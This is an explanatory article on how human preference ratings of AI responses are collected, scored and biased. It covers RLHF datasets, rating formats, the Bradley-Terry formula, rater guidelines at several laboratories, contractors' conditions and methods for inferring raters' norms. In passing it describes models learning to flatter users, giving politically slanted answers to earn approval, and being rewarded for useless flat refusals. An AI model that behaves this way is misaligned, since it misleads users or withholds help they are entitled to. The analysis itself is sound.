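# How human raters judge AI responses: norms, disagreement and bias in preference data

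## How human ratings of AI responses are collected and used

A language model is a program that writes a response to a piece of text, called the prompt. Most prompts allow many responses, and developers ask people to judge them because people can usually tell a good response from a bad one, even when nobody could write a formula for the difference. Anyone who judges AI responses is a rater, whether a paid contractor or a visitor voting on a website. Preference data is a collection of prompts, candidate responses and human judgements of those responses. Developers train models on this data so that new responses resemble the ones raters chose. They also use it to compare models, by counting how often raters prefer each model's responses.

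The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), spread after 2022, when OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the judgements. According to *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*, a lecture at Brandeis University (Zhao, 2026), they ranked four to nine responses for each of some 33,000 prompts, and their preferences shaped the entire system. A model trained this way learns to produce what its raters favour, including what they favour by mistake. The standards raters apply and how far they agree on them therefore matter in practice, and both depend partly on how the judgements are collected.

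### From a prompt to a label

Few developers publish both their preference data and the method behind it. The chip maker NVIDIA did so in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes how its team gathered a little over 40,000 comparisons. The team took prompts from two collections of real conversations between users and chatbots, choosing them to cover a range of topics, levels of complexity and languages. For each prompt, two models from a pool of 17 each wrote a response. Three to five raters, working separately, read the conversation up to that point, compared the two responses, and justified their verdict in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web to check a claim but could not consult a language model. The team then discarded outlying verdicts and the pairs on which raters differed widely, and combined the remaining verdicts on each pair into a single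 label.

Somebody had to choose the prompts, the responses and the people who supplied the labels. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write these choices as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(response A, response B | prompt) × Pr(label | response A, response B, prompt)

A dataset depends on which prompts its makers include, which responses they compare for each prompt, and which response a rater picks. The choice of prompts limits what anyone can learn from the labels. InstructGPT's prompts came from users of OpenAI's API, who, according to Zhao, tended to be English speakers and comfortable with technology. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so their labels contain little information about how a model should handle dangerous requests.

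The choice of responses also limits what ratings can reveal, though this is easier to overlook. If the two responses to every prompt are equally formal, no number of raters can show whether people like formality. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets whose participants received the same instruction, to start conversations that touch on their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models, while Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses with deliberately diverse values. As a result, PRISM's responses differ mostly in style and tone, and in whether the model engages with a topic such as abortion at all. Community Alignment's responses differ in content, such as whether they recommend a luxury option or a cheap one. A developer could therefore learn more from PRISM about refusals than about which values people want in an answer.

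Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers prefer to collect judgements on responses from the model they are training, or from a closely related one. Models have different writing habits, so a comparison of two other models' responses may not show the habits that need correcting. The data can therefore become outdated as training changes the model, and the developer may then want new responses and new ratings of them.

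### Rating formats

The most common format is the pairwise comparison, in which a rater judges which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The simplest version has two buttons, but many interfaces add a tie, and many ask how much better the winner is, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the rater has to favour one response. The scale of Wang and colleagues has three strengths of preference in each direction and no tie, plus an option for pairs in which neither response is valid. Without such an option, a rater who sees two made-up answers must still choose one, which Zhao lists among the sources of noise in preference data.

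Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce a graded answer to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so much of this detail never reaches the model. Strength of preference is also hard to compare across raters. In NVIDIA's data, labels from raters hired through the firm Scale AI clustered around "better", and those from raters hired through another firm, Translated, around the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their raters differently, though Translated's raters may also have had easier prompts.

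A rater can instead rank several responses at once, as InstructGPT's contractors did. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36. Ranking produces many pairs with little effort, but a person who has ranked nine responses is unlikely to have compared each of the 36 pairs directly.

With a numerical scale, the rater scores a single response, for example four points out of five, instead of comparing it with another. Developers can turn these scores into pairs by matching the highest-scoring response to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, did this with scores from an AI judge. The weakness of numerical scales is that two raters who find a response equally good may give it different scores.

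With any of these formats, raters can give an overall verdict, which is a single choice or score that sums up the whole response. The alternative is to score each quality, such as accuracy, clarity or tone, separately. Zhao shows the difference with an exercise in which students compare two explanations of opportunity cost for a high-school student, one long and formal, the other short and chatty with an example about a $15 lunch. Each group first writes its own criteria, then every student scores both explanations and picks a winner. A student might score the long one higher for completeness and the short one higher for suiting its reader, but the overall verdict shows only which of these mattered more.

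The thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's response is the least informative format, since it records one bit of information about one response. It takes the user almost no effort, and developers can train on it with methods such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which do not require comparisons between responses. Written criticism and marks on individual words carry far more information, but they take more effort to collect, and developers seldom use them on a large scale. The format can also change the answer a rater gives, which makes datasets harder to compare.

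### Who the raters are

Professional contractors produce the datasets for the most popular models, according to Lambert. A developer signs a contract with a data vendor, the two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor assigns people from its workforce. Lambert, who helped commission human data at the AI company Hugging Face, describes a small contract as worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want. For NVIDIA's dataset, two vendors supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and experience as software engineers to judge code.

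Crowdworkers take on small tasks through an online marketplace. They are usually screened less and have weaker ties to the project. The early public datasets relied on crowdworkers or volunteers. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's HH-RLHF (2022) and Open Assistant (2023) as examples, and attribute some of the poor data in both to limited quality controls. Researchers recruit study participants, often from a survey panel, to learn what a particular population thinks, so the participants' backgrounds are part of the data. In PRISM and Community Alignment, participants also started the conversations themselves.

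Ordinary users rate responses while using a chatbot for their own tasks. The chatbot may show them two responses side by side and ask which they prefer, and the company may use the choice for training or only to compare versions of its model. Users know what they wanted from the prompt, while a contractor judging a stranger's prompt has to guess, but nobody has told users which standard to apply. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with prompting the question of whether the author of a prompt should judge the responses, since that person may reward a model for agreeing with them.

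### From choices to scores

A pile of pairwise choices does not yet tell a developer how good any one response is. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952, and that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modelling. It gives every response a score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

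The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. For example, if A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so A should win about 69% of comparisons. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

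Fitting the formula means finding the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Suppose the formula gives A a 69% chance of being picked over B. If a rater picks A, the fitting procedure widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to the remaining 31%. If the rater picks B, it narrows the gap in proportion to 69%. After many comparisons, these adjustments balance out.

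The formula assumes that one score per response can account for all the raters' choices. Suppose a third invented response, C, has a score of −0.3. The formula then predicts that B will beat C 67% of the time and that A will beat C 82% of the time, because the differences in score add up. No set of scores would fit raters who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The 69% preference for A over B could mean that every rater was torn between the two, or that 69% of raters were sure of A and the rest were equally sure of B.

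Developers train reward models to score responses that no rater has seen. The scores predict which responses raters would prefer. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an existing language model, and added a layer that turns its internal state at the end of a response into a single score. They then trained the whole model to make these scores fit the raters' choices under a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. They excluded pairs from training if the pooled label was a tie.

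In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF, the language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty commonly keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage. For InstructGPT, it scored responses to about 31,000 prompts in place of the 40 contractors. Some developers leave out the separate reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected responses, a method called direct preference optimization. Zhao objects that this makes biases harder to find, because there is no reward model to inspect.

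When Wang and colleagues ran RLHF with the reward model that worked best for it, the Llama model's score on MT Bench, a set of 80 test conversations, rose from 8.29 to 9.24. GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, scored the responses, so the gain is only indirect evidence that people would prefer the new ones.

### Votes on a public leaderboard

Arena uses the same formula to rank whole models. The website started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types a prompt and receives responses from two models whose names the site hides. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor can continue the conversation with the same two models until casting a vote. The site then reveals the names and draws new models for the next prompt. Users can also pick two models by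 name and compare them, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official ranking.

The ranking software, which the company released with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, needs little more than a table listing the two models and the winner for each vote. It computes a Bradley-Terry score with a margin of error for every model, and an extended version adjusts for response style. Arena's April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. If those votes date from before the model's public release, the score is preliminary until enough new votes come in.

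IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of the rankings, shows how small the margins can be. In the week to November 29, 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the general table with 1527 points, give or take 10, from 4,255 votes. Gemini 4 Argon followed with 1520, give or take 5, from 28,856 votes, so the order of the two is uncertain. Under the convention of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, the leader has a 51% chance of winning a vote against the second-placed model and a 54% chance against the tenth, which is 26 points behind.

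### What human ratings are still used for

Human raters no longer do all of this work. When a program can check responses, developers can build preference pairs without human raters. For example, a program can identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, or test whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. AI models now do some of the remaining judging. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could criticise and revise its own responses using a list of written principles, and so produce preference pairs with no human labels. Lower cost is a large part of the appeal. In AlpacaFarm, a 2023 research project that used GPT-4 (now several generations old) as the judge, simulated ratings cost about $600, while human ratings would have cost about $13,000. Zhao reports that the simulated ratings agreed with human raters 65% of the time, and that human raters agreed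 with each other about 66% of the time.

In training, people now mostly judge questions that have no right answer. Lambert's examples are which poem is better and which tone is kinder. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can check. They also observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models. By Lambert's account, which runs to 2026, people also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Many newer teams use no human preference data, and only the companies that build the latest models know how much they rely on human and AI judgements. It is therefore reasonable to infer from hiring and from informed observers that human ratings still matter in training, but the laboratories have published no accounts that confirm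 the amounts.

There is more direct evidence that ratings are used to compare models, because companies pay for these comparisons. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) reports that AI laboratories and other businesses buy detailed analyses of how Arena's users judge their models. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, put annualized revenue above $100 million and counted more than 82 million votes, both the company's own figures. Laboratories also enter unreleased models under code names, and the votes can influence which version they go ahead with. Arena's *How It Works* discloses that the company passes some of its users' feedback to developers to help them build better models, so a vote cast to compare two models may also shape a later one.

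## The rules raters are given and the conditions they work under

Visitors to Arena vote by whatever standard they like. A paid contractor usually works from a written guide, which may penalise things the contractor enjoys, such as a compliment or an emoji. Both record that one response beat another, so one has to read the instructions to tell whether the labels reflect people's tastes or a company's rules. How closely raters follow those instructions depends on their time, pay and knowledge of the subject.

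### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

A norm is a standard for judging whether a response is good or bad, and a written norm is one stated in the raters' instructions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive instructions, which impose such norms, from descriptive instructions, which do not. A prescriptive instruction sets one standard for every rater, such as "mark down a response that praises the user's plan without giving a reason". Raters give their own views when the instruction is descriptive, as in "which response would you rather receive?"

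Prescriptive labels suit a developer who wants a model to apply one policy consistently, because all the raters were trying to apply that policy. They reveal little about what people think of the policy. Descriptive labels can show how opinion varies across a population, and a developer can use them to predict how different people would judge a response. The developer must still decide which of those people the model should follow. Pooling the labels into a single reward model makes that decision by default, in favour of whichever view is most common among the raters.

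When two raters apply the same rule and disagree, one of them has made a mistake or the rule is unclear, and a supervisor can correct either problem. Raters who are asked for their own opinions can disagree and both be right, so a supervisor can check that they were paying attention but cannot mark an opinion wrong.

Many instructions fall between asking raters for their opinions and giving them detailed rules. "Choose the more helpful response" sounds like a rule, but each rater has to decide what counts as helpful. Röttger and colleagues tested a similar case with Twitter posts that might count as hate speech. One group of raters gave their own opinions, a second followed detailed guidelines, and a third received only a short definition. The group with detailed guidelines agreed with one another far more than the group giving opinions, and the short definition produced no comparable gain.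 A developer who names a quality without defining it in detail will therefore probably collect something close to opinions. Close agreement does not show that the guidelines were good, since raters can apply a bad rule consistently.

### Three early approaches

In 2022, three laboratories gave their raters very different amounts of guidance. These instructions are now out of date, but the laboratories published them in more detail than is usual today.

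OpenAI wrote the most explicit guide to weighing one quality against another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the contractors for InstructGPT judged whether a response was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful response was clearly written, answered the question the user meant to ask, and did not ramble. A truthful one did not make things up, and a truthful summary used only what the original text contained. A harmless one did not cause physical, psychological or social harm, which ruled out abuse and bad practical advice.

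These qualities can conflict. OpenAI had contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training a model to refuse a user's request raised design questions they left for later.

Even under the later ranking, a contractor could favour the more helpful response if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine, law or a loan application. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that contractors ask themselves which response they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help them. This is a descriptive question about what the contractor prefers, so OpenAI was relying on personal taste where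 its several pages of rules did not settle a case.

From the start, Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would be as valuable as a smaller set they had checked closely.

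The researchers collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In one task, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful response, so the researchers had to reverse these labels before training on them. A flat refusal is rarely the more harmful response, so after the reversal it tends to be labeled the better one, even if it is useless. Because crowdworkers judged one quality at a time, the researchers set the tradeoff between the two themselves when they chose how to mix the datasets.

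Anthropic asked crowdworkers a largely descriptive question, in Röttger and colleagues' sense, and used the answers to train one model for everybody. Later researchers have had to infer from the crowdworkers' choices what they had in mind.

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defined "good" in much more detail for a research chatbot called Sparrow. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules, including that the model should not give medical advice, pretend to have a human identity or claim to have a body. A rater received a single rule, tried to make the model break it in conversation, and then rated the result on a scale from definitely breaking the rule to definitely following it. In a separate task, raters compared responses and chose the best one overall.

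With this design, a developer can see which rule a response broke, not just that raters preferred another response, and can drop one rule without discarding the judgements about the others. However, collecting the data takes a lot of work because every rule needs its own conversations. The rules also don't determine which response is better when two responses break different rules, so DeepMind still needed overall comparisons. After training on both kinds of judgement, Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

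### Project Lily

The most detailed evidence of current practice comes from a leak. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology site 404 Media, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge possible responses. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages, user prompts and the rating system, and interviewed a person who works with the prompts. After he published, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website that mentions human review for improving models, but it has not published the guides.

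For each task, contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they believe the user wants, and then rate and criticise a set of responses. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which retells Cox's findings. Writing the summary first makes raters commit to an interpretation before they see which response is more appealing, though that interpretation may still be wrong. Some tasks include a summary of the user's past ChatGPT requests, and sometimes of where the user lives, which helps raters infer what the user wants but intrudes further on the user's privacy.

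One guide defines an excellent response as one that understands what the user wants, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a clear, natural and suitably warm style. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, also based on Cox's report, lists flattery, a patronising tone, too many emojis and "AI-speak" among the things contractors mark down. They also mark down claims to human experience, so ChatGPT may say that it found some information but may not speak "as a chef" or tell users that it knows what they are going through. DeepMind's raters enforced much the same rule in 2022.

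These norms are prescriptive, and some conflict with what a user might choose. A person who describes a bad week may like to hear "I know what that's like", but the contractor has to mark the phrase down because OpenAI wants its model to stop using it. A high score in this data therefore means that a contractor thought the response met OpenAI's standard. It doesn't measure what ChatGPT's users enjoy.

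The accounts of Project Lily do not fully agree on accuracy or tone. Tom's Hardware reports that contractors do not grade factual accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams probably do, whereas the guide that Cox quotes counts accuracy as part of an excellent response. Both could be true if contractors are expected to reward accuracy but not to check facts. The guide also asks for warmth, while IBTimes Australia describes a push towards more restrained, professional language, which could leave contractors unsure how warm a response should be. The person Cox interviewed complained that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another.

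### OpenAI's public rules

OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. It is written for the model and the Lily guides are for people who judge the model, but both describe what OpenAI considers a good response. Both discourage flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes an edition from early 2025 in which OpenAI wants its models to act like "a firm sounding board" for users' ideas instead of handing out praise. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that a model should give critical feedback when appropriate, without steering users towards an agenda of its own. A rater who applies both rules has to distinguish useful criticism from a lecture, and two careful raters could disagree about which one a response contains.

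OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025, October edition) allows more exceptions on style than the reported norms of Project Lily. It gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, the highest level, but guidelines, the lowest, give way even when the user has only implied a different wish. If a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies. By the same logic, a user who writes in emojis can reasonably expect some back. A contractor who deducts a point for every emoji would be teaching the model a stricter rule than the published one. OpenAI may ask raters to summarise what the user wants before they score the responses in order to prevent this, but the reports do not say how contractors should treat such exceptions.

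Someone who asks for code might want a lesson or only a program that runs. OpenAI said it wrote down defaults for such cases because a model that worked out the answer from general principles every time would be harder to predict. Similarly, if nobody tells raters which kind of answer to prefer, each will decide alone, and the model will learn from a mixture of their decisions.

A year later, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance from the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the edition of October 29, 2026, which is built around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI argues that a model's responses should suit each user's preferences, which vary with language, culture and the individual, and that the user's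 own comments and context are the evidence for those preferences. Six weeks earlier, Cox had described contractors scoring style against a common guide. OpenAI has not said publicly whether it has since changed that guide or sees the contractors' norms as a sensible starting point for users who have expressed no preference.

OpenAI was firmer on objectivity. Infobae reports that users can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model should not adopt one merely because it expects the user to like it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The good response reports what supporters and critics of the decision think, while the bad one blames the court's conservative majority. thezvi remarks that a model aimed above all at getting a thumbs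 up would give the slanted response. The user's rating could easily conflict with the written norm here, and OpenAI has chosen the norm.

thezvi also objects to how OpenAI described its deletions. Among the passages that went were sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious, along with mentions of kindness. OpenAI classed these as style guidance. To thezvi they are matters of character, and deleting them is a mistake. The dispute has a practical side for anyone writing a guide for raters. If kindness is a style, it can vary with the user's taste, and a curt response to a user who likes curtness loses nothing. If it is a value, every rater should reward it.

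### The same two responses under different rules

The rules can change which response a rater prefers, as an invented example shows. A user pastes in a letter from her mother's doctor and asks for an explanation in three simple sentences. Response A has three clear sentences, but the last one adds that her mother can stop taking the tablets once she feels better, which the letter does not say. Response B is faithful to the letter but takes eight sentences. It begins "I remember how worried I was when my own mother fell ill" and ends with two heart emojis.

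Response A probably wins under the rule that InstructGPT's contractors followed when labelling training data. The rule put helpfulness first, and A gives the user the length and simplicity she asked for. A rater might object that wrong advice about tablets helps nobody, but under this rule accuracy comes second.

B wins under the rule for InstructGPT's final evaluations because truthfulness and harmlessness now come first. The exception for a much more helpful response does not apply, because medicine is a high-stakes subject.

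Under the norms reported from Project Lily, B loses points for the invented mother and perhaps for the emojis. It is unclear from the reports whether contractors penalise only obvious mistakes. If they do, and the rater misses the mistake about the tablets, A wins again. If the rater compares each response with the letter, as the guide's word "accurate" might suggest, B could still win.

The two responses and the user are the same under all three schemes. Pooling the labels would make raters appear to disagree even if they had all followed their instructions perfectly.

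### Ratings outside a rater's expertise

Raters can judge accuracy only if they know the answer or have time to look it up. In December 2024, Google reportedly made this harder for some of the contractors who evaluate its Gemini models. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarises a TechCrunch report based on internal guidance for contractors at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm. Previously, contractors could skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, for instance in coding or mathematics. The new guidance told them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form.

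One contractor asked whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the task to someone better. Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content, and that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy because raters are asked to rate only what they understand. It added that the ratings do not directly change its algorithms but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work.

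Google's defence is reasonable for formatting, since a person needs no medical training to notice a broken table. It is weaker for an overall verdict, because a rater who cannot follow the medicine may have nothing to base a preference on except which response is tidier, and the single score will not reveal that. Google did not explain in its reply how it uses the notes in which raters report not knowing the field. Little harm follows if it leaves out those raters' accuracy ratings, but if it averages them in with the rest, the average will contain guesses.

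Nine months after the change, raters still described being given tasks outside their expertise. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One anonymous rater had recently been told to check the accuracy of a question about astrophysics and another about mathematics, but knew nothing about either subject. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a professional writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. She told Bansal that she kept imagining a newly diagnosed patient searching for what she was editing.

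### Time, pay and changing guidelines

Deadlines limit how much a rater can check, even in a familiar field. One rater told Bansal that her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of around 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task has two responses of that length, reading them once at an ordinary speed of about 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which leaves 11 minutes to check both sets of claims, compare the responses and record a verdict. Another rater, Rachael Sawyer, described having 10 minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day. A rater with so little time can still judge tone and layout at a glance, but has to open a citation to check it. Shorter deadlines could plausibly shift ratings towards what is quick to see, but Bansal's interviews cannot establish this. They show only that the first rater began to doubt her work.

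According to the workers, GlobalLogic's pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones. At $16 an hour, cutting the timer from 30 minutes to 15 lowers the wage cost of a task from $8 to $4. Jackson-Artis said her managers first told her to put quality above quantity, but within days were asking why she was taking so long. Two months later, a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

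Pay varies a lot between projects. Cox's contact on Project Lily reported earning more than $50 an hour. Nieman Lab, a site about journalism, describes a freelance reporter, Eliza Partika, who earned between $17 and $20 an hour on most projects at Outlier, a platform run by the data vendor Scale AI. She worked mainly in 30-minute blocks, rating responses in real, anonymised chats against a rubric, or list of criteria. These figures come from individual workers and can't represent the whole industry, but they show that some "professional contractors" earn about three times as much per hour as others for broadly similar work.

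Changes to the guidelines also cause problems, because a label is correct only under the rules in force when it was given. In April 2025, GlobalLogic gave its raters a document, seen by the *Guardian*, that redefined some safety violations. Repeating hateful or sexually explicit material that the user had introduced no longer broke the rules. Sawyer said that a response containing a racial slur would have been a violation a year earlier but could now be acceptable if the slur came from the user. Google said that its hate speech policy had not changed, although in December 2024 it had added an exception to its public policy for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

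The raters' rule changed in April 2025, so anyone who combines ratings from before and after the change without recording their dates will find identical responses with opposite labels. One of Bansal's interviewees said that the rules changed too fast for raters to apply them consistently, and that she had no idea what her ratings were for.

The same interviewee said that when two raters disagreed, they met to settle the difference, and in her experience "the more domineering of the two" bullied the other into changing the rating. Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told Bansal that discussion can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or stronger motivation tend to sway the group. Such a meeting makes sense for a prescriptive task, where one rater may have misread the rule. When the rating is a matter of taste, there is no error to correct, and the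 meeting only removes one of the opinions. In both cases the file then records two raters in agreement, which looks like stronger evidence than it is. NVIDIA's raters worked separately, so they could not influence each other this way.

### Raters who use AI or stop trying

Some raters use chatbots to do their work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on further internal documents and on accounts from three anonymous contractors who worked on projects for OpenAI, some of which involve more than 10,000 people. Two of the three said that contractors had been fired for using AI, and one of them thought it happened all the time. Another contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's contacts, confirmed that its contracts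 forbid the use of language models and that it removes anyone it catches using them.

The people who check contractors' work use their own judgement to spot AI use. Under the documents' rules, they may not use AI detectors, because these are unreliable, or use AI themselves, including the grammar checker Grammarly. They look instead for repetitive wording, frequent em dashes and work finished suspiciously fast, and they weigh these signs together. They must not tell contractors which signs gave them away. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder for an honest contractor who writes quickly and often uses em dashes to answer an accusation. Neither the documents nor the contractors give a rate of false alarms or the number of AI-written ratings that go undetected.

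A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst response. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* gives the rest of the quotation, in which the contractor doubts that this makes much difference among hundreds of other raters but feels "paid to make AI worse". Nothing connects this person to OpenAI's projects in particular, and one person's account doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

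Invented numbers can illustrate its effect. Suppose 80% of conscientious raters prefer response A to response B. If one rater in ten answers at random, A's share falls to 77%, because the other nine tenths still choose A 80% of the time and the random raters choose it half the time. If those raters instead pick the response they think is worse, A's share falls to 74%. In the Bradley-Terry formula, A's lead over B shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21 in the first case and to 1.05 in the second. A still wins in both cases. The contractor is therefore partly right, because a few saboteurs in a large pool narrow the gap between the scores without reversing it. But if a project collects only one verdict per pair, no other votes can outweigh a bad one.

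Raters who rely on AI could do more damage than raters who guess, because their errors may not cancel out. Suppose the careless tenth all consult a chatbot that picks the longer response, and B is longer. A's share drops to 72%, and ratings on every other pair are biased towards length in the same way. A model trained on these ratings would learn some of the chatbot's preferences as if they were human ones. Removing the contractors afterwards helps only if the developer also removes the ratings they submitted.

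## The norms that raters' choices reveal

Raters may ignore some of the norms in their instructions and apply others that nobody wrote down. A revealed norm is one that researchers infer from raters' choices. If raters pick the response without emojis 80% of the time when the two responses are otherwise alike, they behave as if they had a rule against emojis, even if none of them could state it. For some widely used preference data, there is little other evidence of raters' norms, because Arena sets no standard for its visitors and Anthropic let its crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

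Researchers usually look for revealed norms by testing ones they already suspect. If they suspect that raters like flattery, for example, they measure how flattering each response is and check whether raters tend to choose the more flattering one. This approach misses any norm that nobody has thought of, so Movva and colleagues searched seven preference datasets without first listing suspected norms.

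### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an expressed preference if it predicts which response raters pick. Measurable preferences depend only on the responses, so a developer can list them before collecting any ratings.

A dataset can only show raters' preferences about features that vary between its responses, and these features are very different in PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, they include whether a response gives real information about abortion, mentions being an AI, or consists of the single word "yes". In Community Alignment, they include whether a response stresses community ties, technology, thrift, tradition or the environment. None of the features found in Community Alignment concerns refusals, so it provides little evidence about how raters judge them,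 regardless of how many raters took part.

### From two responses to a coefficient

The first of the method's three steps reduces each pair of responses to a few differences. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers (1,536 in this case), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team embedded both responses and subtracted one list from the other. The resulting list contains much information about how the responses differ, but a person cannot interpret it.

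To make the numerical difference between two responses readable, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with a few features and then rebuilds the original numbers from them. The network had 32 features and could use about four per pair. With so few, it does best when each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs, such as one response using emojis and the other none. A positive value means that response A has more of the quality, a negative value means that response B has more, and zero means that they don't differ in it. The team trained a separate network for each dataset. Giving a network more features mostly produced near-duplicates.

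The second step gives each feature a name, since until then it is only a number. The team showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and asked what distinguished the responses, which produced phrases such as "refuses user's request". To check each phrase, a second model judged which response fitted it better in 300 other pairs. The team kept the phrase only if these judgements correlated reliably with the feature's values. In an average dataset, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with only about five when the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising numerical data. But the average correlation across all the autoencoder's features was 0.33, so the phrases are rough labels.

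In the third step, a logistic regression estimates how each feature is related to the raters' choices:

P(rater picks A) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The constant α allows for a habit of picking whichever response comes first. Fitting the regression means finding the values of α, β and γ that best predict the choices. Longer responses often win, so without the length term, a feature such as "gives examples" could appear popular merely because examples make a response longer.

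The size of β shows how strongly the feature is tied to winning. Suppose β is 0.5 and the pair is otherwise even, so that A has a 50% chance of winning. If A has one standard deviation more of the feature, its chance rises to 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. With two standard deviations more, it rises to 73%. A response that already had an 80% chance gains less from one standard deviation, reaching 87%, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

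Coefficients are hard to compare, so Movva and colleagues also report a gap in win rate, which is how much more often response A wins when it has the feature than when response B has it, with length held constant. Because they shuffled the order of the responses, a gap of +20 points means the response with the feature wins about 60% of the time and the other about 40%.

### How well the features explain the choices

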